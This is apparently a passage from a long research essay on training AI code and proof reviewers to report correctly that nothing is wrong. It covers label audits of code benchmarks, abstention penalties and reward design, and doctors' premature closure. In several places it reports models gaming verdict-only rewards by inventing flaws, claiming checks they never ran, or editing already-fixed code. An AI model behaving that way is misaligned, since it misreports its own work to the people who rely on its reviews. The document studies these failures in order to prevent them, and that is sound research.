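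A developer can make a pair of programs, one correct and one faulty, by repairing a real fault or by planting one in correct code, though planted faults may differ from real ones. Either way, the two versions should differ only in the fault, but Farrag found that 277 of the 528 distinct "buggy" programs in one code-review benchmark would not compile, mostly because of bad indentation. A model trained on them could learn to spot bad indentation without understanding what any program does. In 28 cases, restoring the indentation produced an apparently correct program. The benchmark still counted those as buggy, although its instructions to reviewers were to ignore indentation.

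Harmless oddities in programs are like ossification centres in X-rays. A loop may skip the first item because that item is a heading, or a function may ignore an error because the next step handles it. Careful work can also look suspicious. DeepSeek, for example, objected to the realistic trading costs in a clean backtest. If the inference from X-rays is right, including such cases should help a model learn which unusual features matter. A developer could find more of them by running an existing reviewer on clean programs, checking its alarms, and keeping the false ones.

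The training set should include partly fixed programs, so that "leave it alone" isn't always the right answer when somebody has already worked on a bug. Agents left most of the half-fixed programs in FixedBench unedited, and training without such programs could strengthen that habit. Programmers' incomplete repairs that somebody had to finish later, taken from a project's history, can be more realistic examples than a weaker model's failed repairs. The complete and incomplete repairs should have similar descriptions and each come with a new test, so that an agent can only tell them apart by how the program behaves.

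### Checking that clean cases are clean

Labels of "clean" are easier to get wrong than labels of "faulty", because a single failing input proves that a program has a fault, but passing every test so far doesn't prove that it has none. If a reviewer reports a fault in a program wrongly labelled clean, the scoring will count that correct report as a false alarm.

Farrag found this problem on a large scale in November 2026, when repeating Jin and Chen's experiment, in the benchmarks they had used to test code reviewers. In one benchmark, each test defined a function containing three checks but never called it. Any program that loaded without an error therefore passed, including all 533 entries labelled correct and 252 labelled buggy. When Farrag made the checks run, 26 of the entries labelled correct failed, as did every one labelled buggy. Running the tests on a few programs known to be broken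 would have exposed the problem.

Farrag then audited the labels using the strongest public tests, which left 424 programs labelled correct. Further checks found defects in 79 of these, nearly one in five. Many failed on inputs that the tests never tried, such as negative numbers or integers too large for the language to store. One task, whose description also contained a wrong example, asked for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. For 7, the program labelled correct returned 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which isn't divisible by 7.

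The corrections greatly changed how prone the six models seemed to be to false alarms.

| Labels used | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, verdict with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| After the audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| After the further checks | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Better labels account for only part of the fall, because the last two rows also include Java programs and use a stricter method of reading each model's verdict. The defects in 29 programs are also debatable because they appear only at a numeric limit, and counting those programs as correct raises the final figures to 5.0% and 8.7%. Even so, a developer who trusted the original scoring would have thought the models raised far more false alarms than they did, and might have trained them to report less.

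Programs that models flagged were especially likely to be mislabeled. Farrag examined 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix. Of these, 77 were defective, 29 had ambiguous requirements and 23 showed no defect. The other six kept a classification from an earlier check. In 39 of the defective programs, the fault was new to Farrag, but a model had already identified it in 29 of them.

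It is risky to collect difficult clean cases by keeping the ones a reviewer gets wrong. In Farrag's set, more than half of the programs collected that way would have been faulty. Training a model to accept them would teach it to ignore real defects. Ambiguous programs don't belong among the clean cases either. A developer can label them "undetermined" or add the missing requirement.

Checking only flagged cases has its own bias, however, because a faulty case that every model misses stays in the set as clean. Farrag found one by chance, a Java program that all six models had accepted but that failed on an input that had exposed a defect in another program. A developer should therefore also check a random sample of the unflagged clean cases.

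Radiology teachers have the same problem. Boutis and colleagues took their labels from the hospital's official reports and asked another radiologist to review any that seemed uncertain. If a radiologist had confidently missed a small fracture, that ankle would still be labeled normal, and a student who noticed the fracture would be told it wasn't there.

### What wrong labels do in training

Wrong labels can also make a trained model worse. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, studied SWE-Gym, a collection of bug reports for training coding agents by reinforcement learning. An agent gets a reward if its repair passes hidden tests. Every task needs a change to the code, so the study is about label quality, not the share of clean cases.

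Two AI models from different companies judged whether each test might reject a correct repair. If either model judged that it might, coding agents wrote an alternative repair that followed the bug report and ran the test on it. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable repair. Some tests required an exact error message or a function name that the bug report didn't mention. What counts as reasonable is partly a matter of opinion. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the doubtful tests without knowing the verdicts, and both agreed that 33 required something the agent couldn't have known. At least a quarter of the different repairs that passed the tests were wrong.

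To see how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained some copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 512 original tasks and others on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. They ran each version three times and tested it on two standard bug-fixing benchmarks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
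| Original tasks, replacing those the model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Training on the audited tasks raised scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points over training on the original ones. These gains are modest, and individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every run on the audited tasks had a larger average gain than every run on the original tasks. Some of the gain may have come from the replacement tasks, since the audited set included more difficult tasks that the model could learn to solve.

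Replacing the tasks that the model never solved is a common way to clean a training set and takes far fewer resources, but it did not help overall. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task eight times, and training favours the attempts that scored better than the others. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing. Tasks with a test that no reasonable repair could pass were mostly harmless because all eight attempts failed. The damaging tasks were those that the model solved only sometimes, and for the wrong reason. In one, the bug report asked for a warning without giving its wording, but the hidden test required an exact sentence. All eight attempts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence passed, so training rewarded the wording rather than the repair.

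The same mechanism would affect clean cases. If an agent correctly leaves a program alone 99% of the time, only about 8% of sets of eight attempts will contain both right and wrong answers. If it leaves the program alone half the time, nearly every set will. Easy clean cases therefore soon teach the agent little, and most of the learning comes from cases where it reports a fault only some of the time. Farrag's results suggest that many of these cases will be mislabelled, because the reported fault may be a real one that the tests missed.

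A developer who can't check every clean case should therefore start with the ones where the model's answers vary, and change a label only if an input makes the program fail. A rougher audit may be enough for the rest. Zhang and colleagues tried one that used only a single AI model's judgement of the tests and ran no alternative repairs. It matched the full audit on 91% or 95% of tasks, depending on the model. They have not yet tested whether training on tasks selected that way works as well.

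## Rewarding a correct null finding

Accurate labels show which answers are right, but a developer still has to decide how much reward each answer earns. The obvious choice, 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, can favor a model that always gives the more common answer. If 90% of the training cases are faulty, a model that answers "faulty" every time without reading anything earns 0.9 on average, while one that examines each case and gets 85% of both faulty and clean cases right earns only 0.85. If 90% of the cases are clean instead, always answering "nothing wrong" earns 0.9.

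A perfect reviewer would earn a reward of 1, so training could in principle improve on a reviewer that always answers "faulty". But it may get stuck there once every attempt at a case gives that answer and earns the same reward.

If half the cases are clean and half are faulty, a model that always gives the same answer earns an average reward of only 0.5. A developer who can't change the mix can weight the rewards instead. If 90% of cases are faulty and a right answer on a clean case is worth nine times as much as one on a faulty case, always answering "clean" earns the same as always answering "faulty".

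### Adding a third answer

Even with balanced cases, this reward gives the model no reason to admit doubt, because a guess might earn 1 and "undetermined" earns nothing. A developer can make guessing risky by giving +1 for a right verdict, 0 for "undetermined" and −λ for a wrong verdict. If a verdict has probability p of being right, it earns on average

p − λ × (1 − p).

This is better than the 0 for "undetermined" only when

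p > λ ÷ (1 + λ).

With λ = 3, the model should commit to a verdict only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. With λ = 10, the threshold is 91%.

A reviewer has only two verdicts to choose from, so the more likely one always has at least a 50% chance of being right. The penalty λ therefore has to be greater than 1 for "undetermined" ever to be the better answer.

The set of cases still needs to be balanced, even with the penalty. If 90% of cases are faulty and the penalty λ for a wrong verdict is 3, a model that always answers "faulty" still earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average. If half are faulty, it earns 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and a model that can't tell the cases apart does better to answer "undetermined". If the developer has made a case impossible to settle, they can count either verdict as wrong and give "undetermined" the full reward of 1.

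### Training without a penalty

Much of the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models has given a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This is equivalent to setting λ to 0, so the model's best strategy is always to guess.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions that have no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the owner hasn't stated its weight. The right response is a form of "undetermined", not a null finding. The researchers made some of the maths questions by deleting necessary facts from ordinary problems. Two models trained to reason at length abstained correctly 24% less often, on average, than the models they were trained from, even in maths and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts, and some expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a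 definite answer. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse.

A comparison using Tülu 3 is a more direct test of the reward, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. (A small language model decided which replies counted as abstentions, and it was right in 88% of the cases that people checked.)

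The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. A later paper, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to report it. Sonnet similarly acknowledged on FixedBench that a bug had been fixed but edited the code anyway. In both cases, the model seems to have detected the relevant fact but not learned to act on it.

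### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried the three-way reward and called it "reinforced hesitation". They first stated the penalty in the prompt, without any training. Eleven models answered 1,273 medical exam questions, with "I don't know" as an option and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. No model ever chose "I don't know", although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. Some models did react to the penalty on harder science questions, where GPT-4o's rate of "I don't know" rose from 5% to 21%.

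Training with the penalty had a much larger effect. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on difficult maths problems, using a different λ for each copy.

| λ | Threshold | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
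| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and reduced the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced the share of wrong answers by another 2.5 points but reduced the share of right answers by 19 points.

Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether the models declined the right problems by giving the declined problems to the copy trained without a penalty. That copy solved 88.5% of all problems but only 34% of those that the λ = 1 copy had mostly declined, so the λ = 1 copy was mostly declining problems that were hard for this model. But the copy trained without a penalty solved 75% of the problems that the λ = 10 copy had declined, so most of the answers lost at that penalty would have been right.

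If the penalty is too high for the model's ability, the model may stop answering. Without a penalty, a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, got about half of a set of medical questions right. With λ = 5 it answered 7% of them and got 87% of those right, and with λ = 10 it declined 99.6%. The threshold for λ = 10 is 91%, higher than the accuracy of any of the medical copies.

A model can also become too cautious temporarily during training. A copy trained with λ = 10 declined 97% of easy logic puzzles at about step 80, but only 10% by step 300. A developer who judged it at step 80 would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was too high.

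Some of the hesitation looked more like giving up. Of 44 "I don't know" answers that the researchers examined, 59% gave time or effort as the reason, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". The λ = 10 copy failed to solve one puzzle on 72% of attempts, though the unpenalised copy solved it every time. In one of these failed attempts, it followed the same reasoning as a successful attempt but stopped just before the solution.

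A developer might prefer one model that adjusts to the penalty stated in the prompt, since a payment system and a prototype need different standards. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model to do this, but changing the stated penalty moved its rate of "I don't know" answers by only 8 percentage points, while the rate differed by 34 points between the separately trained copies.

Another approach is to train a model to state its confidence and apply the threshold afterwards. If the model states a confidence q and its answer has probability p of being right, a suitable reward is proportional on average to

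2pq − q².

This is highest when q = p, so the model gets the most reward by reporting its true confidence. One model can then be used with any penalty. In the maths test, this method did about as well as reinforced hesitation when errors carried no penalty. At λ = 10, it got 43% of problems right, while the specially trained copy got 63%, and both got about the same share wrong. The model stated high confidence in some wrong answers, and its confidence in many right answers fell below the strict threshold.

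Every question in these experiments had an answer, so they tested when a model says "undetermined", not whether it can recognise a clean case.

### Different penalties for misses and false alarms

A reviewer's false alarms and misses rarely do equal harm, so they need separate penalties, F for a false alarm and M for a miss. Let q be the probability that the case has a fault. A correct verdict still earns 1 and "undetermined" earns 0.

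Reporting a fault earns q − (1 − q) × F on average, which is better than "undetermined" when

q > F ÷ (1 + F).

A null finding earns (1 − q) − q × M, which is better than "undetermined" when

q < 1 ÷ (1 + M).

With F = 3 and M = 19, the model should report a fault when the probability of a fault is above 75%, return a null finding when it is below 5%, and otherwise say "undetermined". If F × M is 1 or less, the range for "undetermined" disappears. The model then uses a single threshold to choose the better verdict, like a doctor who must either treat a patient or send them home.

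So far, "undetermined" has carried no penalty, but somebody usually has to investigate those cases. If the developer sets a penalty of 0.2 for that answer, the range of probabilities in which it is the best answer shrinks from 5–75% to 6–70%.

The penalties also depend on how common faults are in training. If half of the training cases are faulty but only 10% of the cases met in use are, the earlier correction for the base rate turns a 75% chance of a fault into 25%. A model that kept its training standard would therefore report suspicions that had only a 25% chance of being right. To restore the intended thresholds, the developer can multiply F by nine and divide M by nine, giving penalties of 27 and about 2.1.

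### When the verdict is right but the reason is invented

These rewards depend only on the verdict, so a reviewer can earn the full reward by rejecting a faulty program for an imaginary reason. Researchers encountered imaginary faults early on with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how people inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then ranked several critiques of it. Another model learned to predict these rankings and supplied CriticGPT's reward.

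CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers paid to review the code, but it also invented more bugs and raised more nitpicks, complaints too minor to be useful. It did both less often than ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI gave this as one reason its trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs.

The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues turned this into an adjustable trade-off. They generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest total of

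predicted quality + length modifier × number of passages criticised.

A higher modifier selected critiques that were more thorough but contained more false claims. Changing the modifier, like steering a model away from edits, adjusts how readily the model finds fault without retraining it.

CriticGPT had little opportunity to learn to report that nothing was wrong. Most of the programs it trained on contained an inserted bug, partly because the researchers thought it would learn less from code without serious faults. The search method used to produce longer critiques also forced each one to begin by quoting a passage of the code. Training only on unmodified code produced much worse critics. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because people agreed less about a critique's quality when they had no known bug to compare it with.

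Even so, many of CriticGPT's alarms were useful. When it found a problem in an answer that one rater had called "flawless", a second rater lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when second raters had no critique to read.

### Meta-verification

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to stop a verifier from earning a reward for invented flaws. Their verifier reads a mathematical proof, describes any flaws and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal error. Experts scored a set of AI-written proofs in the same way. At first, the reward was

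R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

R_format is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. If an expert scored a proof 0, a verifier that also scored it 0 earned full reward, even if every flaw the verifier described was imaginary.

To close this loophole, the experts graded a sample of the verifier's analyses on whether the flaws were real and justified the score. The researchers used these grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade analyses in the same way. They then trained the verifier further with the meta-verifier's grade as a third factor:

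R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

R_meta is 0 if all the claimed flaws are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. The table shows the verifier's reward in six situations, assuming the layout is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Expert's score | Verifier's answer | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, with a real flaw that justifies it | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, with only invented flaws | 1 | 0 |
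| 0.5 | 0.5, with only invented flaws | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1, with no flaws | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5, with an invented flaw | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, with no flaws | 1 | 1 |

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, so the reasons it gave became more truthful, while its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so some of it may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

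For correct proofs, the new reward removes the half mark that a verifier used to get for inventing a minor flaw, but it does not check the work behind a null finding. The meta-verifier's instructions are to accept an analysis that found no errors "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof, and to ignore anything favourable the analysis says, so only the expert's score can show that a null finding is wrong. A verifier that checked every line of a correct proof gets the same reward as one that checked none. A verifier can also still get half the reward by clearing a proof with minor errors (fourth row of the table), whereas guessing at the errors could get it nothing.

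This is partly because a claimed flaw gives the meta-verifier something specific to check, and a null finding doesn't. Shao and colleagues rely on repetition for null findings. In the last two rounds of training, they labelled a new proof correct only if many separate analyses found no flaw that the meta-verifier confirmed. They report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. Since all the analyses come from one model, though, they probably miss some of the same flaws.

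They also trained a model to judge its own proofs, because it tended to call them correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment make up the other 24%. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof and explains the flaw honestly earns 0.24, while one that calls the same proof correct earns 0. A model that writes a correct proof earns 1 if it says the proof is correct and 0.76 if it calls the proof fatally flawed. The model therefore always gains from being honest about its work, but gains much more from getting the proof right.

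### Training a verifier on more correct proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also rewards a verifier for its reasons. The verifier writes an assessment and a list of errors, and an empty list counts as the verdict "correct". On a correct proof, an empty list earns the full reward of 1, however little the verifier checked. On a flawed proof, the verifier earns 1 for finding all the errors that matter, 0.75 for finding the decisive one but missing lesser ones, 0.5 for rejecting the proof with weak or wrong reasons, and 0 for an empty list.

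Inventing a flaw can therefore still earn a reward of 0.5 here, whereas meta-verification in DeepSeekMath-V2 would reduce it to 0. If more than two-thirds of the training proofs are flawed, a verifier that rejects every proof for an invented reason earns more than a verifier that always returns an empty list.

Kong and colleagues added one change at a time and tested each version on 94 proofs held out of training. Clean cases here are valid proofs. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the distance between valid and flawed proofs on the bell-curve model of suspicion scores.

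| Version of the verifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Distance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 51.6% | 76.1% | 0.7 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 67.3% | 65.5% | 0.8 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 72.1% | 66.1% | 1.0 |
| More difficult proofs, mostly flawed | 79.8% | 56.8% | 1.0 |
| More correct proofs | 77.0% | 81.4% | 1.6 |
| Accepting a proof only if eight runs all accept it | 85.0% | 79.4% | 1.9 |

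Rewarding only the verdict mostly made the verifier more suspicious. Rewarding its reasons as well helped it catch more flaws without raising more false alarms. Adding difficult proofs, most of them flawed, made it more likely to reject proofs but did not improve its ability. Practice on mostly abnormal X-rays had the same effect on the Dutch students. With only 94 test proofs, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

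The largest gain came from adding about 1,200 correct proofs. Specificity rose by nearly 25 points while sensitivity fell by less than 3, so the verifier's decision threshold had not merely shifted. Kong and colleagues made these proofs by repairing flawed ones as the experts suggested, then checking the repairs with strong models. The verifier may therefore have learned from flawed and correct versions of the same argument, which would help it recognise the flaw itself. They didn't compare training on repaired proofs with training on unrelated correct ones, so they can't show that the similarity mattered.

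General-purpose models without this training varied widely on the full set of 888 proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 79% and rejected 73%. An analysis of 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected found that it had been too strict on 94 of them, for example by treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A training set for a model that is too strict in this way needs correct proofs that omit the steps mathematicians normally omit.

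### Rewarding the search

Neither of these rewards depends on how the verifier reached a null finding. A developer could reward answers that describe a thorough search, but a model can claim it tested empty lists and negative numbers when it tested nothing. The instructions for DeepSeek's verifier already ask it to explain why it doubted steps that turned out to be correct. If the meta-verifier rewarded these explanations, the verifier could learn to invent doubts and dismiss them.

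With code, a developer can instead reward a check that would have exposed the fault. For the function that used to crash on an empty list, the developer keeps a fixed version and a broken one but shows the agent only the fixed one. The agent concludes that the crash is gone and submits a test to support its answer. The scoring program runs the test on both versions. A test that calls the function with an empty list will pass on the fixed version and fail on the broken one, so the agent gets the reward. If the test passes on both, the agent gets nothing, even if it describes the test impressively.

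Multiplying the reward for the verdict by the search score can erase penalties. If a miss carried a penalty of −19 and the search score were 0, the product would be 0, and a careless miss would be penalized less than a careful one. DeepSeek can multiply its scores together because none of them is negative. Here, the search score should change only the reward for a correct null finding.

For example, a correct null finding could earn 1 point with a useful test and 0.25 without one, while a miss loses 19 points either way. With a useful test, the agent should return a null finding if the chance of a fault is below 5%. Without one, the threshold drops to 0.25 ÷ 19.25, or about 1.3%. The agent can still clear a program just by reading it, but only when it is nearly certain there is no fault.

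Proofs and scans usually can't be checked by running a test. For these, a developer could give the model the faulty and clean versions separately and reward it only if it judges both correctly. A model that always gave the same answer would then get no reward, and one that guessed at random would succeed a quarter of the time. A reviewer with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would get 81% of pairs right if its errors were independent. This method doesn't show how the model searched, but the model can't raise its score by describing checks it never made. Closely matched pairs are harder to find in medicine, although the broken and healthy hips from the same X-ray are nearly such a pair.

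Both methods cover only the faults the developer thought to include. An agent trained mostly on crashes from empty lists may learn to test for those and little else. The hidden faults therefore need to vary, and some should be of kinds the agent hasn't seen in training.

The reward for "undetermined" needs a similar check, because a model can use that answer to avoid work. Abstain-R1, a method described by Mohamadi and colleagues, trains a model to decline questions with missing information and rewards it for correctly identifying what is missing. A developer could do the same with the coding agent by removing a package the program needs to run. The agent would then get the full reward for "undetermined" only if it tried to run the program and named the missing package.

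## Preventing premature closure

A reviewer with good training and a sensible threshold can still settle on an answer too soon. Doctors have argued about the causes of premature closure for decades, and two studies from November 2026 found similar behaviour in AI models.

### How doctors settle too soon

Croskerry's *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* defines premature closure as accepting a diagnosis before fully verifying it, and quotes the maxim "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops." Croskerry blames premature closure for a high proportion of missed diagnoses.

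The best-known evidence comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), in which Graber and colleagues examined 100 errors by hospital and clinic doctors, found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved an injury, and 33 patients died. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where possible, and identified 548 contributing factors in 93 of the cases. Mistakes in reasoning contributed to 74% of the errors, and problems in the organisation, such as poor communication, to 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

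But Graber and colleagues knew how each case had ended. Once an autopsy has revealed a torn aorta, any doctor who stopped looking before finding it seems to have stopped too early. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* has the same weakness, but it records the order in which biases appeared in 30 emergency cases. Anchoring, or fixing on an early piece of information, affected 16 cases and was usually among the first biases. Premature closure affected 10 and came fourth on average. That order fits the view of Al Essa and colleagues that closure follows from too much confidence in an early idea.

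Al Essa and colleagues tested their view on 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each student diagnosed 12 written cases. Four had no distracting detail, four had one at the beginning and four had one at the end. For example, a man with cirrhosis of the liver had once had prostate cancer surgery, which tempted students to conclude that the cancer had returned. A computer recorded how long students spent on each part of the case.

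| Distracting detail | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors matching the detail (0 to 1) | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

An early distraction cut accuracy by more than half, and students spent about 11% less time per word. A late one misled them almost as often without significantly changing their speed, so reading less can't explain all of the errors. The effect may also have been exaggerated because students were told to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct. Al Essa and colleagues add that the students may have skimmed the rest of the case for evidence that supported their first idea, which is not quite the same as ending the search.

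*Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021) describes a Swiss experiment in which 156 medical students and 44 physicians assessed a patient simulator, a mannequin that answered questions through a speaker. The simulated patient was having a heart attack. He told everyone that his family doctor had sent him to hospital, but he told only some participants that the doctor suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Those participants got five minutes instead of four, so that they had time to check the suggestion.

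| What the patient reported | Students who were right | Physicians who were right |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency, with no diagnosis | 48 of 52 (92%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| A suspected heart attack | 49 of 52 (94%) | Not tested |
| A suspected pulmonary embolism | 14 of 52 (27%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

Students who heard the wrong diagnosis asked as many questions as those who heard none, typically seven, but usually only one of the seven tested for an embolism. Students who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to reach the right answer. Students who had shown on an earlier questionnaire that they knew these features were typical of a heart attack were no more likely to ask about them.

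A routine test could have caught many of the errors. Although only 15 of the 23 misled physicians named a heart attack, 21 either named it or ordered a full electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that would probably have revealed it. Among the misled students, the figure was 28 of 52. (The physician trial was small and ended early because the difference in diagnoses was already clear, which can make an effect look larger than it is.)

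Radiologists have studied a related error called satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality makes them less likely to find another. A radiologist who spots a broken rib may overlook a small tumour in the lung behind it. The rib is broken, so checking that finding again would not reveal the missed tumour. The cognitive autopsy identified a similar habit, "search satisficing", in nine of its 30 emergency cases. A code reviewer would make the same error if they reported a minor bug and missed a security hole a few lines below.

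### Closure or missing knowledge?

Some researchers argue that lack of knowledge is often mistaken for premature closure. A doctor who doesn't know how a disease presents can't consider it, and someone reading the record later may conclude that the doctor stopped thinking. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* notes that Graber and colleagues attributed only about 3% of their cases to missing knowledge, and reports the argument that such studies underestimate that share.

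Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, tried to separate the causes of diagnostic errors by tracking which results students opened and asking them to explain each diagnosis. The 88 students got 304 of 704 cases wrong. Braun and colleagues attributed 24% of these errors to poor diagnostic skills, such as misreading an X-ray, 16% to missing knowledge and 10% to premature closure. One student looked for signs of a collapsed lung, saw none and diagnosed a viral infection, but the lung had collapsed. More time or open-mindedness would probably not have helped, because the student couldn't read the image.

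Missing knowledge and skill clearly explain more errors than premature closure among students, but not among the physicians in Frey, Braun and colleagues (2023), *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*. The 24 physicians completed 111 difficult cases involving hormone disorders and got 52 wrong. Premature closure accounted for nine errors, missing knowledge for eight and poor skills for one. The most common cause, with 12 errors, was mistaking one disease for a similar one, which may itself reflect a gap in knowledge. All of these counts depend on a researcher choosing one main cause for each error, even though several may have contributed.

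The two explanations also overlap. Al Essa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which distracting information had no effect on doctors who knew the findings that distinguish similar diseases. Yet Meyer's students often knew the relevant symptoms and didn't ask about them. A remedy may therefore have to both supply knowledge and make sure people use it.

### Remedies for doctors

The usual advice is to slow down and reflect. A doctor might list the findings that don't fit the diagnosis, name an alternative and ask what would distinguish the two. The physicians studied by Frey and colleagues spent a median of 250 seconds on test results in the cases they got right and 199 seconds in those they got wrong, which suggests that slowing down might help. But nobody assigned them to spend more time, and easy cases could hold a doctor's attention differently. Their median confidence was 8 out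 of 10 whether they were right or wrong, so they couldn't have used it to decide when to slow down. In Meyer's experiment, most students accepted the wrong diagnosis despite the extra minute.

Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011) proposed two kinds of checklist. A general checklist prompts the doctor to pause and reflect, while a specific one lists the diagnoses not to miss for a particular symptom. The specific checklist supplies knowledge as well as a reminder, so it could help whether the doctor doesn't know about a diagnosis or just hasn't thought of it.

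The evidence for such remedies is weak. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* found limited evidence from real healthcare settings, and no strong evidence that warning doctors about error-prone situations and giving them tools against bias reduces errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that bias and missing knowledge contribute about equally to diagnostic failure, and that training against bias alone has had inconsistent benefits. AI developers are therefore better off giving a model a list of specific things to check than telling it to "be careful and consider alternatives."

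### Reviewers that settle on an imaginary fault

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether 12 models could review designs for digital circuits. Engineers write these designs in languages such as Verilog and divide them into modules, each with a written specification. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules, each with a correct and a buggy module that share a specification. Ninety-seven of the buggy modules are real failures by AI code generators, and engineers wrote faults into the other 17 by hand. Simulation confirmed that every module was correctly labeled as correct or buggy.

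Each model received the specification and one module, could not run anything, and had to answer "correct" or "buggy", or abstain. The table shows six of the 12.

| Model | Buggy modules missed | False alarms on correct modules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

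Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while false alarm rates ranged from about 2% to 59%. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, did badly on both. Altogether, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times.

Many false alarms came from misunderstanding Verilog. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct multiplier on the grounds that shifting a four-bit number would cut off its highest bits. But the calculation takes its width from the eight-bit wire that receives the result, so nothing is lost. Other models rejected code over timing or reset requirements that didn't exist, or flagged legal features of the newer SystemVerilog language as errors. All 12 models rejected one supposedly correct module, but its specification and reference design disagreed, so the rejections were reasonable.

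A "buggy" label can be wrong too. Mahmud removed six pairs in which the failing module did the same job as the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing or starting values. Those pairs had produced half of the apparent misses.

### Putting the reasons before the verdict

The standard instructions asked for a verdict followed by a short reason. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so anything it works out after the verdict comes too late to change it. Gemma 4 31B, for example, declared a module correct, then wrote that the specification required a different logical operation and that "the implementation is buggy". In 15 answers, a model's explanation contradicted its verdict.

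Mahmud then asked the models to give the reason first and to trace the circuit's signals and timing step by step. Accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma, and all 15 contradictory answers became correct. To find out which change mattered, Mahmud also tested each one alone on these three models. The table shows the average results for all four combinations.

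| Order of the answer | Told to trace step by step? | Accuracy | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then reason | No | 73.5% | 2.6% | 50.3% |
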